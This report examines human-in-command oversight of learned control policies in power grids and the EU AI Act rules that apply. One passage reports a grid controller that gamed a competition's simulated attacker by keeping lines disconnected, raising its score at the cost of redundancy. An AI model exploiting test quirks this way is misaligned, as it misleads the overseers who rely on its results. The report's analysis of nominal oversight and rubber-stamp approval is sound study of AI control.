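# Human-in-command principles for AI in critical infrastructure: choosing learned control policies and answering for them

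## How is critical infrastructure controlled today, and what is a learned policy?

Human-in-command is the principle that people decide whether, when and how to use an artificial intelligence (AI) system, and stay answerable for what it does. In critical infrastructure, meaning networks such as power grids, railways and air traffic control, the AI system may be a learned control policy. This is a rule, found by a computer through trial and error, that turns the observed state of the network into an action, such as opening a switch or rerouting a train. Most of the evidence about such policies comes from electricity transmission, the high-voltage part of the grid.

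The industry uses "operator" for both people and companies. In ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2007* (2025), part of the desk manual of the company that runs most of the Texas grid, a "Desk Operator", who is a person, sends instructions to "Transmission Operators", which are companies. Below, "operator" always means the person on shift, and "network company" means the organisation that employs that person. "Policy" is also ambiguous, and below it means the trained rule, never a government's or a company's public policy.

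### The control room

A shift supervisor oversees the ERCOT control room, which has separate desks for scheduling power stations ahead of time, real-time operation and the security of the transmission network, among others (ERCOT, 2025). A learned policy for the grid would do part of the transmission desk's work. The operator at that desk must run the network so that the worst single failure cannot cause instability, an uncontrolled split or a cascade of outages. ERCOT allows that operator to cut off customers if necessary, without asking anyone senior.

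Much of a grid operator's job is monitoring. An alarm display with eight tabs shows equipment status, line overloads and voltage violations. A second program, contingency analysis, starts from the present state of the grid and calculates what would overload if any one element were lost. North American standards require such an assessment every 30 minutes (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024, *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies*). If the program fails, ERCOT's operator and a support engineer have to continue the assessments by other means.

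Operators still find remedies largely by hand. According to Anderson and colleagues, experienced operators recognise a familiar kind of situation, think of an action that fits and play it through in their heads, then check it in a simulation. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) described the same habit at RTE, the French transmission company, where operators worked across dozens of screens with few tools that recommended anything. Five years later, *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), written partly by staff of grid, rail and air traffic companies, gave nearly the same account.

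Other teams narrow the choices before the operator sees them. NESO's *What does a day in the ENCC look like?* describes how the British national control centre divides the work. Forecasters start estimating demand weeks ahead and refine their figures until 24 hours before delivery. From 24 hours to four hours ahead, a strategy team settles which circuits and power stations will be available. An energy team balances supply and demand minute by minute over the last four hours.

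This division follows from how long each remedy physically takes. Switching a line is quick, but starting a power station can take hours. Mussi and colleagues use the term "last time to decide" for the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If a line will overload at 15:00 and the only useful power station needs two hours to start, somebody has to decide by 13:00.

Automatic protection operates underneath all this. Relays measure current and voltage on each line and open its circuit breakers when they detect a short circuit, typically within about a tenth of a second. No person approves that action because there isn't time. A moderate overload leaves more time, because a line takes minutes to heat up and sag. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator that disconnects a line once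 it has been overloaded for more than three five-minute steps in a row, or immediately if it carries over twice its limit. Learned policies for grids are meant for decisions between a few minutes and a day ahead, which people now make.

### Congestion and its remedies

Every line has a thermal limit, and the network as a whole has limits on voltage and stability. Congestion occurs when flows exceed those limits, or would exceed them after a plausible failure. The usual standard, N-1 security, requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single element.

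Suppose two identical lines run side by side, each able to carry 100 megawatts and each carrying 60. Nothing is overloaded. But if one line fails, the other has to carry 120, so the pair is already congested under N-1 and may carry only 100 between them. In a meshed network the flow from a lost line spreads over many others, and engineers estimate the result with a simple linear formula:

flow after the loss = present flow + L × flow on the lost line

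Here L is the share of the lost line's flow that moves to the line in question. In the example L is 1.

One remedy is redispatch, in which the network company pays a generator on one side of the bottleneck to produce less and another on the other side to produce more. This works reliably but is expensive. Balancing the British transmission system cost £2,506 million in 2023/24, including these payments, according to NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation*, a benchmark of the field from late 2025.

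The other remedy changes how the lines connect. An operator can take a line out of service or rearrange a substation, where lines, generators and loads attach to heavy conductors called busbars. Moving some of these connections to a second busbar sends power along different paths. Han, Xu and Hill (2026), in *Power Grid Topology Control*, point out that this needs only existing circuit breakers, which often last for tens of thousands of operations. Its effects also reach across the network, while a change in generation acts more locally.

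Switching is hard to plan because there are so many possible arrangements. A substation with ten attached elements and two busbars has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, arrangements, half of them mirror images. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) count 405 switching actions on a test grid of 14 substations, or 203 after removing the mirror images. NESO reports that, in practice, companies use one change from a prepared list, or in rare cases two. It estimates that considering two or three at a time could save it up to about £75 million a year. Switching is also risky. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023) tested switching plans against wind that differed from the forecast. More than three quarters of the actions still reduced congestion, but a small minority produced far worse overloads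 than doing nothing.

After a breakdown, rail dispatchers change a train's speed, route or platform, often within minutes, and on a busy network each change delays other trains. In air traffic control, a supervisor decides when to split a block of airspace into smaller sectors and when to merge them again, weighing the traffic against the number of controllers on duty.

### Learning by trial and reward

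Reinforcement learning is the usual way to produce a learned policy. At each step, a program called the agent receives the state, a list of numbers that describes the system, and picks one of a set of allowed actions. The system then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that the designers have arranged to be high when things go well. The policy is the rule that picks the action, given the state. Training starts with a poor policy and adjusts it over many thousands of steps to favor choices that brought more reward. Mistakes made early in training could black out a real power grid, so the agent trains in a simulator that calculates the power flows.

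Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a policy of this kind on a 14-substation grid. The state included the loading of every line, the output of every generator and the busbar to which each element was attached. The menu held 219 switching actions. The reward rose with spare line capacity and with time survived, and fell with overloads, illegal actions and collapse. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

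r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a discount, here 0.99. With five-minute steps, a reward an hour away counts for about 89% of an immediate one and a reward a day away for about 6%. So the discount is itself a judgement about how far ahead to look. After 200,000 training steps the policy kept the grid running for three full weeks in 37 of 100 unseen scenarios. Doing nothing managed 3.

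### Why a learned policy is hard to inspect

Anyone can read a written procedure and see what it tells operators to do. Under ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2038* (2026), in force since 1 September 2026, an operator acts when a predicted overload approaches 98% of a line's emergency rating. The operator first checks that the prediction fits the present grid and the measurements. If it does, and at least 2% of a change in some generator's output would flow through the line, the operator activates a constraint, and the dispatch program shifts generation to satisfy it. The operator logs every action. An engineer who thinks 98% is too late can point to the number and argue for another. ERCOT also lets operators reorder the steps, skip some or add their own.

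Dmitruka and Freivalds's policy is a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units. The connections between those two layers alone have 65,536 weights. None of these weights stands for a threshold or a reason, so the policy contains no threshold that people could debate. Engineers can run the policy and see what it does, but only in the situations they think to try.

To get a readable policy, Dmitruka and Freivalds trained a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests with 100 possible endpoints, to copy the network. The tree agreed with the network's first choice in 78% of test states and performed better than the network, lasting three weeks in 59 of the 100 scenarios. But the tree relied mostly on which busbar equipment was attached to, while the network relied mostly on line loadings. The tree therefore doesn't explain the network's choices, and a company that wants a policy it can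 read would have to run the tree itself. The company would also need more than a readable policy, because in one scenario that the tree completed, it briefly pushed a line more than 20% over its limit. Dmitruka and Freivalds conclude that real use would need hard limits outside the policy.

### What one number hides

The overload went unnoticed in the totals because a reward adds everything up. The 2026 competition in which Krame Kadurha and colleagues took part scores each run as 0.8 times a mark for operating cost plus 0.2 times a mark for the use of renewable energy. A controller with marks of 70 and 40 scores 64, and so does one with marks of 60 and 80, so nobody can tell from the score alone which is cheaper to run and which uses more renewable energy. The weights also make one point for cost worth four points for renewable energy, and whoever chose them made that decision for every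 later hour of operation. A training reward that sums several aims works the same way.

Fuxjäger and colleagues show how much a controller's behavior can vary even when its results are good. They gave a partly learned controller an adjustable preference between redispatch and switching, and ran it on about 245 simulated days with congestion.

| Preference for switching | Congestion left (doing nothing = 100%) | Switching (switching only = 100%) | Redispatch (redispatch only = 100%) |
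|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.48% | 2.82% | 95.71% |
| 0.5 | 0.39% | 56.59% | 20.38% |
| 0.75 | 0.37% | 84.61% | 3.35% |
| 1 | 5.20% | 100% | 0% |

The three middle settings perform almost equally on congestion. However, one incurs nearly all the redispatch costs, while another incurs hardly any but does thirty times as much switching. An operator on a stormy night and a finance department might well choose different settings.

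Simplifying the reward does not remove the problem. Zetto and colleagues trained the same kind of agent with six different rewards. The agent survived longest, for 7,937 of 8,064 steps, when the reward was a yes-or-no signal for survival. With a composite of several aims, it survived for only 4,484. But the survival signal does not discourage needless switching. Multi-objective reinforcement learning instead keeps the aims separate, as a list of numbers.

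### Deployment in 2025 and 2026

All these experiments ran on Grid2Op, a simulator that RTE developed. Learned policies have done well there, and Fuxjäger's team won the 2022 competition with one, but such policies no longer have a clear lead. In November 2026 Krame Kadurha and colleagues reported a controller that has no learned rule and combines optimisation with short simulations. It completed 189 of 208 week-long test scenarios on a 118-substation grid. The learned components the team had tried in earlier versions brought no measurable gain.

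Some of that success came from a quirk of the competition's simulated attacker, which does not attack a region if one of its target lines there is already disconnected. The controller therefore kept one such line disconnected in each region. Over 764 local runs, this cut the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62. Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge that a more flexible attacker could exploit the lost redundancy. High simulator scores are thus weak evidence that a controller is ready for a control room.

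Decision support, where software proposes and people decide, is further along. NESO interviewed six vendors and nine transmission companies and found topology tools in use at 13 companies. Most are used for same-day or day-ahead planning, often with a support team running the simulations and advising operators. GridOptions, at the Dutch company TenneT, gives operators several options for the next day. Only a handful of companies had begun to use machine learning for this, and none had a mature tool fully integrated with its other systems. NESO's recommended plan for Britain schedules a first version for March 2028 and further releases until 2036.

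AI is already used in other parts of grid operation, such as monitoring lines and isolating faults, according to RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*. The report also describes simulations in which overall performance began to slip as more of the parties running a grid adopted AI, because those without it struggled to respond to the others' unexpected moves. The American news of 2026 is mostly about research. In July, Larson (2026) reported in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the Energy Department's Genesis Mission is funding tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. The same month, AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* described a national laboratory and Amazon testing AI aids in a research control room.

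In closed-loop control, software acts on the equipment without waiting for a person. Protection relays do this, and so does ERCOT's dispatch program when it sends new set points to generators, but neither is a learned policy. NESO's list of the best features on the market includes automated execution of 95% of topology actions under rules that operators define. However, it found that the tools as a whole were used only in test environments or for limited control-room support. It reported no company that lets a learned policy switch a transmission grid by itself.

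In September 2025, according to Mussi and colleagues, railway companies were exploring AI assistants for dispatchers and systems that would reschedule trains on their own while supervisors adjusted priorities and delay thresholds. Air traffic control supervisors still divided the airspace themselves, with no integrated tool to support them.

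## What does human-in-command mean, and how does it differ from human-in-the-loop control?

Suppose a railway supervisor sets priorities and delay thresholds, and software reschedules the trains. The supervisor does not approve any individual change, but still has some control over the timetable because different priorities would produce a different one. The closest term for this kind of control in EU documents is "human-in-command". The term began as a political demand, and people have since used it in several incompatible senses.

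### From the 2017 opinion to the 2019 guidelines

The phrase "human-in-command" entered EU policy through the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body of employers, workers and other interest groups. On 31 May 2017 the committee adopted an opinion on AI by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions. Catelijne Muller, a Dutch member of its workers' group, was responsible for the text as rapporteur. The opinion, published in Polish as *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017), recommended a human-in-command approach in which machines remain machines and people keep control over them at all times. The EESC repeated this almost word for word in a January 2019 position paper.

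The formula leaves open what control consists of. Muller was more specific in the EESC press release *Artificial Intelligence*, saying that people should be in command of "if, when and how AI is used in our daily lives", including which tasks they hand over. On this view, a society exercises command when it decides to keep software out of a certain medical decision, even though nobody is operating a machine.

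The opinion also uses the phrase in two narrower settings, work and superintelligence. For work, the committee wanted employees to help develop the AI they would work with, so that they keep enough autonomy and control in their jobs. For superintelligence, the opinion recommends human-in-command just after describing proposals for an emergency off switch. A grid company following the opinion to the letter would therefore face quite different demands under the same term.

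The idea that a person must answer for the machine was also there from the start, under another heading. The European Parliament had suggested studying a legal status for robots under which a robot could itself be liable for damage. The committee opposed this, arguing that liability law prevents harm because producers bear the risk, and that this preventive effect could disappear once the risk passed to the machine.

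A year later, *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence* (Solal, 2018) reported Muller's view that there would always be "a natural person to pursue". It also reported a rule that a person should make high-risk decisions, perhaps with a machine's help, while a machine may make other decisions if a person can explain them. Muller used the words "in command" for this last condition. Read strictly, the rule would keep learned policies from making the riskiest grid decisions. It would also exclude, at any level of risk, any neural network whose decisions nobody can explain. The definition that followed includes neither condition.

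That definition came from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission had appointed in 2018. The group published its guidelines on 8 April 2019, after more than 500 comments on a draft. The page for the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists seven requirements. Under human agency and oversight, it names three approaches, which the full text defines as follows:

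- Human-in-the-loop is the "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system".
- Human-on-the-loop is the capability for human intervention "during the design cycle of the system", together with monitoring of the system's operation.
- Human-in-command is the "capability to oversee the overall activity of the AI system", including its broader economic, societal, legal and ethical impact, and the ability to "decide when and how to use the system in any particular situation".

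The group says that human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". It does not say this about the other two approaches. Its examples of human command are deciding not to use a system in a particular situation, setting levels of human discretion during use, and being able to override the system's decisions. It also holds that, other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

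Later authors often use these terms differently from the guidelines, and the differences matter for a control room. In the guidelines, human-in-the-loop requires only that a person *can* intervene in each decision, whereas many later authors mean that a person *must approve* each decision. Below, the term covers both. The guidelines' definition of human-on-the-loop includes intervention during design, which most later authors leave out. Below, it means that the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can interrupt it.

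The group's definition of command also leaves out answerability, because accountability is a separate requirement, the last of the seven. In *Human-centric artificial intelligence* (2019), adopted that October, the EESC welcomed the Commission's use of some of the committee's principles, but warned that oversight may not be enough to establish who is responsible. It asked for rules that assign responsibility to natural persons or legal entities.

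### Conflicting uses since 2019

Unions and employers never agreed on what human-in-command means. The European Social Partners (2020), the EU-level organisations of both sides, headed the AI chapter of their agreement on digitalisation with a "human in control" principle instead. Two years later, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2022) wrote that the human-in-command principle still "has to be defined". Its demands were stricter than the guidelines. In decisions about employment, it wanted a person to decide, with software assisting at most, and protection for anyone who departs from the software's result.

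The unions also use "human in control" and "human in command" interchangeably. The ETUC's 2025 resolution, *Artificial Intelligence for Workers Not Just for Profit*, places a right to challenge and overturn AI decisions beside a "human-in-control" principle. In a 2026 statement published on the site of industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, the ETUC asked for the same right as part of "human in command".

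Employers also invoke the human-in-command principle. In January 2025 the EESC adopted an opinion on AI at work by 142 votes to 103, after its employers' group had tabled a counter-opinion. According to the EESC, the majority wanted legislation to ensure that humans remain in control in all human-machine interactions. In the counter-opinion (EESC, 2025), the employers argued that existing EU legislation on AI already follows the principle. They also argued, according to the EESC, that following it would make Europe more competitive. The principle settles little by itself, because both sides can cite it for opposite conclusions about the law.

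The loosest version appears in Global Government Forum's *EU advisory body calls for transparent approach to AI in public services* (2024), where the committee explains the principle as recognising that human beings provide public services "at their own pace and with their own requirements".

Most of these texts concern employees whom software manages or assesses. A grid operator's position is different because a learned policy would act on the network, not on the operator. The right to overturn a decision still applies, and the guidelines also count it as part of command.

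Technical authors contradict each other more directly. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Kopeinik, Scher and colleagues, 2023), a white paper from the certification company SGS and the research centre Know-Center, equates human-in-command with a person's active involvement in all of a system's decisions. Its example is a pocket calculator, where the user triggers every operation, and it rates the workload as very high. A page later, it describes human-in-command as supervising a system's operation and deployment status, which is much closer to the guidelines. It acknowledges that authors use the terminology vaguely and inconsistently.

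In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a paper on critical infrastructure, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) describe the person in command as a strategic policy-maker, meaning someone who sets an organisation's course. People define the goals, safety limits, rules of engagement and escalation thresholds, and the AI works only within them. But they assign this mode to crises, such as large-scale infrastructure failures or cyber warfare. For steady operation, they recommend monitoring or no routine human involvement at all.

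The sources best support the guidelines' reading, in which people oversee the system as a whole and decide whether, when and how to use it. Muller originally explained it this way too. The calculator reading would make the guidelines absurd, because if command meant involvement in every decision, it would be at least as demanding as human-in-the-loop, which the same group had just called impossible or undesirable in many cases. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) likewise gives people the final say under human-in-command even when the AI performs autonomously. The committee's phrase "at all times" and the union demands do suggest something more hands-on, but both can fit the guidelines, since the power to override has to exist all the time even if nobody uses it.

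Sharma and Pursiainen agree with this reading of what the person does, but they restrict human-in-command to crises, which is harder to defend. Even their fully automated mode operates within "predefined safety constraints", which somebody must have set beforehand. A crisis is also a poor time to start exercising command because, as they write, stress and information overload degrade human judgement. They have a point that a crisis can make the normal objectives wrong. A company that usually wants to save on redispatch may stop caring about the cost when a storm has taken out several lines. Somebody with authority then has to change the objectives, so command includes revising earlier decisions at short notice.

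### What the person decides, and when

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) sorts oversight by timing. In synchronous oversight, people watch in real time and can intervene immediately. In asynchronous oversight, they review logs or audits periodically. In anticipatory oversight, they shape which actions the system may take, either before deployment or between runs. Approving and monitoring are synchronous. Command is mostly anticipatory and asynchronous, though withdrawing a system may be urgent.

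| | Human-in-the-loop | Human-on-the-loop | Human-in-command |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person decides | Whether this action goes ahead | Whether to interrupt | Whether to use the system, for what, and with which objectives and limits |
| When | At each action | While the system runs | Before use, at reviews, and when conditions change |
| Information needed | The proposed action, its predicted effect and the alternatives | The live state, and a sign that something is wrong | Test results from many situations, the forecast, and a record of past actions |
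| Typical failure | Approval becomes routine | Attention fades | Harm comes to light late, or control exists only on paper |

Several of these entries follow *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which uses "over the loop" to mean setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance. It treats approval as the strongest and slowest form of control. Monitoring does not slow the system, but it depends on vigilance, which declines over time. Aggregate review can cover many decisions but detects harm to individuals late.

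The same work requires two kinds of information that are easy to overlook. A monitor needs a signal that distinguishes a bad action from one that is merely unusual. On a power grid the two can look alike, because a search through hundreds of switching actions may find a good one that no operator has tried. Whoever reviews the system at a higher level needs a record of what it did. A record of its predictions isn't enough, because a policy could forecast line loadings very accurately and still switch far more often than anyone intended.

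### 288 decisions a day

Suppose a learned policy chooses an action every five minutes. Over a day that makes

24 × 60 ÷ 5 = 288 decisions.

If an operator spends two minutes checking each one, the checks take 9.6 hours, or 40% of a 24-hour day, on top of handling alarms, contingency analysis and phone calls. Choosing a policy for the day is one decision, and even if the operator spent an hour on it, that would be about a tenth of the time.

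A two-minute check also leaves only three of the five minutes before the next decision, and the grid keeps changing meanwhile. Kopeinik and colleagues consider human-in-the-loop control unsuitable for highly dynamic systems that need real-time decisions.

This comparison overstates the advantage of human-in-command, however, because in many five-minute steps the best action is to leave the grid alone. If the operator had to approve only the switching, and the policy switched ten times a day, the checks would take 20 minutes a day. So the case against requiring approval depends heavily on how often a policy acts and which of its actions need checking. A company could find this out from simulations before choosing a mode.

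Choosing a policy also has larger consequences than approving an action, because a bad choice can affect all 288 actions instead of one. An operator approving an action can check it and its predicted effect, but to choose a policy, the operator has to judge how it will behave over the coming hours, which nobody can do in two minutes at a screen. Most of the work moves to the engineers who test the policies beforehand, and the quality of the operator's decision depends on those tests.

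### The case against command without approval

The most serious objection to human-in-command is that a person can be in command in name only. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system's behaviour responds to people's reasons. A system that runs on its own and allows intervention only in extreme cases does not meet this condition. Tracing concerns the person held responsible, and it is not met if a company names a manager who neither understands the system nor can change it. If an operator selects "Policy B" at six in the morning and afterwards has only a stop button, the arrangement could fail both conditions.

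A company can also lose command gradually. Mail & Guardian's *The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails* (2026), an opinion piece that uses an electricity network as its example, distinguishes human override from operational fallback. Operators may be free to switch the AI off but have stopped practising the task. Other sources of information may have disappeared, or procedures may assume that the automated analysis is always available. Switching the AI off would then remove a tool the operators need without giving them control. The piece offers no documented case, but the mechanism is plausible, and a company can test for it. The piece suggests occasionally running control rooms with part of the AI unavailable to find out what slows down and what has to stop.

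A controller may also take a rare bad action, like the few in Fuxjäger and colleagues' tests that made overloads far worse. Someone who had only chosen the controller that morning would have no chance to stop it, and a review the next day would come too late.

The objection that human control is only nominal has a fairly good reply where people can choose among several policies. The settings of Fuxjäger's controller differed widely in how much they switched, so an operator who wants little switching on a stormy night can get it. The controller's behaviour then follows from the operator's reason, as tracking requires. A single policy with an on-off switch would give the operator much less control. The reply fails if the policies differ only in name, or if the operator doesn't know how they differ.

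The usual safeguard against rare bad actions is a set of hard limits outside the policy, which block certain actions even if the policy selects them. These limits cover only what somebody foresaw and wrote down. For other bad actions, a person who reviews the action before it happens may be the only safeguard, so the objection still partly holds.

### The case against approval

Human approval turns into a rubber stamp when the number of decisions is high, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. An operator who has approved 200 sensible actions has little reason to study the next one closely, and the well-documented tendency to trust a machine's suggestions makes close review even less likely. The company's log still shows that a person approved every action, even if the review was cursory.

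*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out another problem with software agents that ask their users for permission as they work. The person who wants the job done is also supposed to oversee it. The same problem could arise in a control room, where an operator who needs to clear an overload before the shift ends must also check the proposed fix for faults.

Approving actions one at a time can also miss the trade-off between switching and redispatch. Each of a hundred switching actions may be reasonable, while together they wear out circuit breakers and replace redispatch to an extent that nobody chose. The operator judges only whether each action is acceptable. People consider how much switching they want, compared with paying generators, only when they compare policies or set the policies' objectives.

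Defenders of approval can answer that it is a sensible start. Nearly all interviewees in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that human-in-the-loop is the present default. One practitioner from the energy industry firmly supported it, but expected to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew. Starting with approval has a practical benefit for a learned policy, because each rejection shows engineers a situation in which the policy and an experienced operator disagree. A long run of approvals is weaker evidence, because it may mean that the policy is good or that people have stopped checking. Engineers could find out by occasionally inserting a bad proposal in a training simulator and seeing whether anyone rejects it.

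### Combining the modes

A control room can combine several modes. Sharma and Pursiainen describe their modes as complementary, and expect infrastructure to switch between them or run several at once for different functions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends layering oversight according to the stakes. People would approve the system as a whole and monitor it while it runs, but approve individual decisions only above a certain value or where vulnerable people are affected.

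*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives an example from a hospital. A radiologist sees that the AI has misread an image and changes the report. A clinical safety officer looks for patterns in such errors. A governance committee can restrict the AI to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead can suspend it. People at each level monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, but the scope of their decisions widens from one image to the whole system. The radiologist is in the loop, while the committee and the clinical lead are in command.

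Power grids already combine modes of control. Protection relays act without approval, while ERCOT's operators set constraints and leave the generators' set points to the dispatch program. Setting constraints is a small-scale form of human-in-command control, though it governs a program whose rules engineers can read.

With a learned policy, the difficult part is deciding which actions still need human approval. Sharma and Pursiainen list "service restoration and reconfiguration" under human-in-the-loop because errors there may cause major harm. Taken literally, that category covers every change in how the lines connect, and so nearly everything a topology policy does. But some switching actions are much more likely to cause major harm than others. Moving one connection to a second busbar, when an operator can move it back within minutes, is less dangerous than disconnecting the last spare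 path into a city. A network company could let the policy make changes of the first kind and require approval for the second. The company would exercise command by deciding, before the policy runs, which actions need approval.

### Three ways for an operator and an AI system to share the work

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) is written from the perspective of the control room. The research group includes staff of the Dutch and French transmission companies and the Swiss railways. Their framework has three modes of interaction.

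In "AI-assisted full human control", the AI collects and combines information and may propose promising directions, but the operator carries out every action. TenneT's GridOptions works only in this mode.

In "joint human-AI decision-making", the operator and the AI can each observe, decide and act independently. They may work on the same task in parallel, so each has to know what the other is doing, when and how. The AI may also give specific advice that the operator accepts, rejects or modifies.

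In "full AI-based control", the AI provides what Leyli-abadi and colleagues call autonomous primitives, which are simple functions that run by themselves and whose purpose an operator can grasp intuitively. The operator decides which primitives to use for the task at hand. Ideally nobody needs to intervene inside a primitive. If something fails, the operator must be able to fall back to lower levels of automation and, if necessary, control the details by hand.

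This mode comes closest to choosing among learned policies, although its name suggests that people are no longer involved. The operator decides which automatic function runs, and that function selects the individual actions. With GridOptions, the operator instead chooses a plan, which is a list of actions such as a busbar change at 14:00, and can read all of it before doing anything. A policy's action at 14:00 depends on the wind and the line loadings at that moment, so the operator has no such list to read in the morning. Joint decision-making fits less well because an operator and a policy that both switch the same grid would have to coordinate action by action, whereas choosing a policy divides the work in advance.

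The match is incomplete. An operator combines primitives that do different things, while the members of a policy set are alternatives for a single task. Primitives should also be intuitively understandable, and a neural network isn't, although its general tendency may be. An operator who reads "little switching, more redispatch" knows what to expect on most days, but not when the policy will do something else or what it will do then.

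Leyli-abadi and colleagues also do not present this mode, in which operators choose among learned policies, as ready for use. They want GridOptions to prove reliable, robust and explainable before anyone explores more advanced modes, and they stress that operators need time to learn and to develop trust.

### Four tests of command

The definitions and the objections together lead to four tests, which serve below to judge whether people are in command of a learned policy.

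1. People choose the use. Somebody with the authority to refuse decides whether the policy runs, for which task and for how long. This is the core of Muller's explanation and of the guidelines. If a company's procedures assume that some policy is always running, the choice is no longer open.

2. People set the objectives and limits. They decide which trade-off the policy should pursue and which boundaries it may never cross, and the policy cannot alter either. Picking a policy from a menu counts as setting an objective only if the policies differ in ways that the person understands and cares about. Limits have to come from people in any case, since a choice among policies does not create them.

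3. People can withdraw the system. They can stop the policy at any time and still run the network. A stop button meets half of this test. The other half takes operators who have practised without the policy and tools that work without it.

4. People can be named as answerable. Before anything goes wrong, the company can say who cleared the policy, who chose it and who set its limits. Each of them understood enough to make that decision and had the power to make a different one. Legal liability may fall on the company, as the EESC's reference to "legal entities" allows, but a company that can name nobody inside it fails the test.

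None of the four requires a person to approve individual actions. A protection relay passes them all, although nobody approves its trips. Engineers decide where to install it and set the current at which it opens the breaker, they can take it out of service, and the company knows who signed off the settings. An arrangement in which an operator approves all 288 of a policy's actions a day still fails if that operator had no say in using the policy, cannot change what it aims for and could not run the shift without it.

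## What do laws and official guidance require?

Laws bind network companies, but technical standards do so only if a law or a contract refers to them, and official guidance is advice. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed legal rules on human oversight of AI, but its main duties for power grids do not apply yet. Older rules already settle who may order a change on the grid, usually without mentioning AI.

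### When the AI Act treats grid software as high-risk

Most of the Act's duties fall on the providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. A network company that buys a learned policy is a deployer, and one that trains and uses its own is both.

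Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 2 covers AI systems intended as "safety components" in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Railways and air traffic control instead come under Section B of Annex I, the annex on regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to one of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, the Act for most purposes does not apply directly to Section B systems. Sector laws will adopt corresponding requirements "in due course".

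*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on the Commission's draft guidelines, lists three conditions for an AI system in a power grid to be high-risk. The provider must intend the system as a safety component, the use must be one of those in point 2, and the deployer must be a "critical entity" that its government has designated under a separate EU directive on resilience. The same software could therefore be high-risk at a national transmission company and unregulated at a small local one. A designated company need not reveal its status to suppliers, because it can require high-risk compliance in its procurement documents.

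The first condition causes most of the difficulty. The Act originally defined a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) shows how broadly the second part of that definition could apply. Software that tunes a household gas appliance for efficiency has no safety purpose, but it would still be a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or carbon monoxide build-up.

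The Commission published that draft in May, before the July amendment changed the definition. The European Union explains in the amendment's recitals that the old wording risked classifying too many systems as high-risk. A system now has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation or convenience do not have a safety function.

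The Act's recital 55, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 55*, adds a further test for infrastructure. A safety component directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people's health and safety, but is not necessary for the system to function. A fire alarm in a data centre fits this test well because the computers would run without it. A learned policy fits less well, since a company might come to depend on it for ordinary operation as well as for avoiding overloads.

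### When the duties begin

The EU AI Act's duties for AI in critical infrastructure apply from 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026. The amended Article 113 postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the design requirements and the duties of deployers. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new date for everything in Annex III, which includes critical infrastructure. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the same date.

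Legal 500 warns companies not to expect a further delay, because legislators set fixed dates that do not depend on when technical standards are published. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the core requirements as unchanged.

A system in service before December 2027 stays outside the high-risk rules unless somebody significantly changes its design afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so a state-owned network company would need to know whether it counts as a public authority. For other companies, the length of the exemption depends on whether retraining is a significant change of design. Grids gain lines and wind farms every year, so a policy trained on last year's network may need retraining. The exemption will be short if routine retraining counts as a significant change. Otherwise, a company could run an old design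 outside the high-risk rules for a decade.

### A tool that only proposes

TenneT's GridOptions tool proposes plans but does not carry out any switching itself. If such a tool is not a safety component, the EU AI Act's oversight duties do not apply to it. The European Commission's draft examples for the electricity sector support arguments both for and against classifying it as a safety component.

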